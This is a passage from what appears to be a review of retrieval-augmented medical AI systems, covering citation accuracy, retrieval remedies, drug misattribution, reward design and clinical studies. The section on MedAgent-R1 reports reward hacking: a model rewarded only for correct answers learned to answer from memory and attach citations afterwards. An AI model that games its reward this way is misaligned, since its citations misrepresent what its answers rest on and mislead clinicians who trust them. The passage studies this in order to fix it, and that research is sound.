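The answers averaged nearly five references each. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, and 43.0% of those that Llama cited, contained an essential fact. A passage without one may still support the minor detail it is cited for, so these percentages don't measure how many citations were misgrounded. The models also left more than half of the relevant passages uncited.

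GPT-4o supplied 11.1% of its references from memory rather than from the search, and Llama supplied 34.5% of its references this way. The team looked for a sample of these and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed. A simple check of each reference against the retrieved passages would catch the ones supplied from memory.

### Two remedies

Kim and colleagues then tried one remedy for the missing evidence and another for the irrelevant passages:

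1. **Query reformulation.** The model first answers the question without documents. The software uses that answer, including its reasoning, as the search query. For an exam case, the query now names a diagnosis and not just symptoms.
2. **Evidence filtering.** A second model reads the top 256 passages and decides for each one whether it contains evidence that the question needs. The team trained this filter, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,200 of the students' judgements. The answering model receives up to 32 of the passages that remain.

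They tested the combination on 2,374 questions from five public sets of medical exam questions, none of which they had used to develop it.

| Model | Accuracy, no retrieval | Conventional retrieval | Retrieval with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
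| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

The remedies beat conventional retrieval for all nine models. Compared with no retrieval, they helped the weakest model most and did not help the two strongest, which each lost a point. GPT-4o's half-point gain could easily be due to chance. The pattern was the same on 1,278 published clinical puzzles from the *JAMA* journals. Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.0 points, while GPT-5.4 lost 5.0 with conventional retrieval and 1.0 with the remedies.

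Filtering alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's exam accuracy by 3.9 points, reformulation alone raised it by 4.8, and the two together raised it by 6.6.

Reformulation can mislead the search if the model's first guess is wrong. In one child's case, Llama guessed parvovirus, so the search returned evidence on that and none on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. The method also makes the model write an answer before the search begins, which roughly doubles the slowest step in the pipeline. If the filter rejects every passage, the model answers from memory, as MedTrust-RAG does, but a clinical tool should refuse to answer.

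Higher accuracy does not prove that the answers contained fewer false statements. Kim and colleagues checked this directly on 45 of the *JAMA* cases, using Llama 3.1 8B. The share of factual statements was 88.8% without retrieval, 87.4% with conventional retrieval and 91.1% with the remedies. With so few cases, the 3.7-point gain over conventional retrieval may be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 8.5 points). The improved system's citations were also still irrelevant 36.3% of the time. Both the search and the choice of citations improved, but a clinician could not rely on either without checking it.

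### Why strong models gain less

A strong model has already learned most of the textbook and PubMed material on common exam topics, so retrieved passages add little new information, and irrelevant ones can still make its answers worse. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an on-device system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports the same trend on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health conversations. Adding retrieved text lowered the score by 0.01 for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter one. The developers kept retrieval anyway for safety, traceable sources and local guidance.

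Systems can do much better when the collection is small and the questions fit it. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that searches the guidelines of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. For each of 70 questions, the top ten passages contained everything needed for the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini had a faithfulness score of 0.995 with retrieval and 0.348 without it.

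That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a model that wasn't given the passages can be entirely correct and still get a low faithfulness score. The near-perfect score with retrieval is more meaningful. It suggests that a model given the right guideline text mostly keeps to it, but Kim and colleagues' models rarely had the right text.

A smaller collection is not always better, though. When Kim and colleagues limited their improved system to textbooks, clinical summaries and guidelines, its accuracy on the *JAMA* cases fell below that of the same models without retrieval. A collection of guidelines suits questions about recommended care, but a puzzling diagnosis may depend on a case report that no guideline mentions.

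The exams also leave out the questions for which hospitals most need retrieval, those about last month's guideline, the hospital's own protocol or the patient's record. Training on older public text would not help a model answer these, so even the strongest model needs the documents. Kim and colleagues accept this point, and it limits what a hospital can conclude from their result for GPT-5.4.

### Real evidence about the wrong drug

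Retrieval is obviously useful for questions about new drugs, but these are also the questions where systems most often attribute one compound's results to another. Suppose a clinician asks about gabapentin enacarbil and the search returns a trial of plain gabapentin. The system writes, "In a randomised trial, the drug reduced pain by a third", and links to the trial. The trial exists and the figure is correct, but only for plain gabapentin.

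*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, July 2026) uses its title as the name for an error in which an answer presents one drug's evidence as another's. This is the medical counterpart of quoting the right clause from the wrong contract. The answer can still have real citations, no invented facts and an almost perfect faithfulness score. A strict entailment test should catch a claim that names the wrong drug, but it has much less information to work with when the sentence only says "the drug".

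In controlled tests of 13 models, the error occurred in 8% of cases for the best model and 87% for the worst under the conditions most likely to provoke it. Training on medical text did not prevent the error, and medical and biomedical models had rates as high as 86.7%.

Those are worst-case figures. Caruzzo and colleagues also examined 740 drug-disease pairs in a system already in use and found the error in 7.8% of them. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. A likely reason is that little has been published about new drugs, so the nearest passages are about older, related drugs.

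When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the misattribution disappeared, but the models invented evidence instead. The models apparently supply evidence even when the documents contain none, so it is safer to design the system to refuse when the search finds nothing on the drug in question.

An additional check on whether the cited evidence concerns the right drug did work. It caught 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. In 1,000 answers from a system with the 7.8% error rate, it would catch about 77 of the 78 errors and raise two or three false alarms. According to Caruzzo and colleagues, no existing evaluation framework includes such a check. The knowledge graph that Ji and colleagues use would not necessarily help, because a claim about pain relief may be plausible for both drugs.

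### Rewarding the answer or the evidence

Some systems use reinforcement learning to train a model to run its own searches. The model tries many approaches to a question, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Chen and colleagues showed in their August 2026 work on MedAgent-R1 that rewarding correct final answers, the obvious choice, can make citations much worse.

The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from worked examples with sound citations, then trained it further with different rewards. Claims without a citation again count as unsupported.

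| Training | Average exam accuracy | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Reward for correct answers with support (MedAgent-R1) | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o with the same search tools | 84.3% | 8.8% |

Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5 points but nearly doubled the rate of unsupported claims. The model had learned to answer from memory and attach citations afterwards. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved text with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 17 points for MedAgent-R1 but by only 5 for the model rewarded for correct answers, which had evidently made little use of the retrieved text.

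The paper gives an example of the harm this could do. A model correctly recommends a heart drug and cites a trial, but writes that the drug cut events by 38% when the reduction in the trial was 14%. A clinician who believed the larger figure might monitor the patient less closely or dismiss an alternative.

MedAgent-R1's reward closes the shortcut. Leaving out two small terms for the quality and number of searches, it is:

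reward = *correct* · *gate* + 0.5 · *support*

*Correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An inference model estimates how strongly each claim follows from its own citations. If every claim scores above 0.7, *support* is the average score and *gate* is 1. Otherwise, *support* is −0.5 and *gate* is 0. A right answer whose three claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 earns a reward of −0.25. If the model replaces the third claim with one that scores 0.85, the reward rises to 1.45.

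When Chen and colleagues removed the gate but still rewarded support, unsupported claims rose from 4.7% to 12.8%, because a correct but unsupported answer again received most of the reward.

This is the largest reduction in unsupported claims in any of these medical studies, and accuracy did not fall. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and physicians who checked a sample mostly agreed with its judgments (kappa of 0.82). Still, at a rate of 4.7% per claim, about one in five answers with five claims would contain an unsupported one, assuming the errors were independent. The team confirmed the effect at 14 billion parameters but tested nothing larger. Vendors rarely publish the rewards they use, so a buyer can't tell from accuracy figures whether a commercial search agent has learned the same shortcut.

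### When the sources are web pages

When chatbots cite sources for medical answers, the sources usually come from the open web. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a tool that splits each answer into statements and checks whether the text of the cited sources supports them. Running it on seven models and 800 common medical questions produced about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Doctors checked a portion of the results and broadly confirmed them.

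Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the statements that cited them. GPT-4o with web search was at the better end of that range. About 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

Those two figures imply that the unsupported statements are heavily concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, an answer with only five statements would be fully supported 17% of the time, yet about half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported. It probably found sources that covered the whole answer for some questions and very little of it for others.

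These figures mean that, in early 2025, a reader who followed the links would often not have found what the answer attributed to them. The figures do not measure how often the models gave wrong medical advice. They also do not establish how much search helped, because the results include no version of GPT-4o that differed only in lacking search.

### Accurate sentences that mislead

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that patients could still come away with a false belief even if every sentence followed from a real source about the right drug. A system that answers the literal question may leave out what the patient needed to know and the source's main point.

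The clearest example is a search for "should i get double mastectomy". Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, stated that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to keep the cancer from returning. The cited page mentioned those reasons but also made clear that removing both breasts prevents no more cancer than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with particular genetic mutations. The statement would pass a claim-by-claim check, but without the page's caveat a patient could take it as a reason to have the operation.

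Wong and colleagues measured how common this is by running 178 searches on Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, an AI search engine. They searched for 13 diagnoses that are considered disputed in most of the medical literature, first by name alone and then by symptoms.

| What the answer mentioned | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| That the diagnosis is disputed, when the search was for its name | 100% | 100% |
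| That the diagnosis is disputed, when the search was for its symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| How often complications occur, when the search was for a procedure's complications | 4% | 5% |
| The procedure's benefits, in the same searches | 6% | 10% |

A search for a condition's symptoms assumes that the condition exists, and the systems often answered as if it did. Models without retrieval do something similar when a clinical case contains an invented detail. The wording also changed the sources. Asking why a procedure is dangerous produced largely different links from asking why it is safe. The overlap, measured as the pages in both sets divided by the pages in either, averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer had ten links, about three would be shared for Google and five for Perplexity.

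Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but a defender of these systems could reasonably argue that the experiment included no patients, so it showed what the answers left out but not what readers came to believe. The defender could add that people who search the web without AI also pick pages that suit their question and skim them, and that somebody who asks for the symptoms of a condition may already know that doctors dispute it. The problem might also be easy to fix. The systems mentioned the dispute every time the search was for the condition's name, so a developer could have the software run that search automatically as well.

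The reply convinces me that the amount of harm these answers cause is unknown, but not that the standard test is adequate. A checker that looks only at the sentences in an answer cannot detect missing information. Omissions can be found by comparing the answer with a list of essential facts like those Kim and colleagues use. For the mastectomy question, such a list would surely include the lack of a preventive benefit for most patients. Somebody with medical knowledge has to write the list for each question, so this method works for testing a system but not for checking live answers.

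Clinicians are better placed than patients to notice what is missing, which fits the FDA's stricter treatment of software that advises patients.

### Studies of clinical use

No published study appears to have counted the unsupported claims that clinicians see when they use a RAG system with their current patients. Researchers have mostly tested these systems on exam questions, and any real cases they used were already closed.

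Kim and colleagues' study of 2,019 past dermatology consultations at Yale New Haven is the closest to ordinary practice. The models read each consultation note up to the point where the doctor gave an assessment, and listed possible diagnoses. With both remedies, Llama 3.1 8B put a documented diagnosis first 10.5 percentage points more often than it did without retrieval. Two dermatology residents reviewed 40 of the cases without knowing which system had produced each list. A serious or urgent diagnosis was missing from 6 of the 40 lists in each setup: no retrieval, conventional retrieval and the improved version. Caruzzo and colleagues' 740 drug-disease pairs came from a working system, but their figures describe its output, not how anyone used it.

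Studies of chatbots in general suggest that good output does not guarantee clinical benefit. ScienceAlert describes a study in which chatbots working alone identified the right medical answer almost 95% of the time, while people who used the same chatbots got it right less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. That study tested members of the public and did not concern retrieval. Kim and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which better output from a model did not necessarily lead doctors to make better diagnostic decisions.

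Citations could help clinicians catch errors, but they could also make things worse if the links merely reassure them. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of American and Dutch doctors, some said they checked a model's references and felt more secure for doing so. One preferred Perplexity because it shows its sources. Checking that a source is reputable is sensible, but it would not reveal that a cited trial tested the wrong drug or that the source doesn't contain the claim.

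A trial of manageable size could measure this. Suppose that 10% of the answers clinicians act on contain an unsupported claim, and that a stricter system halves the rate. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 430 checked answers in each group, or somewhat more because answers given to the same clinician are not independent. Kim and colleagues have already had experts grade a similar number of answers (800).
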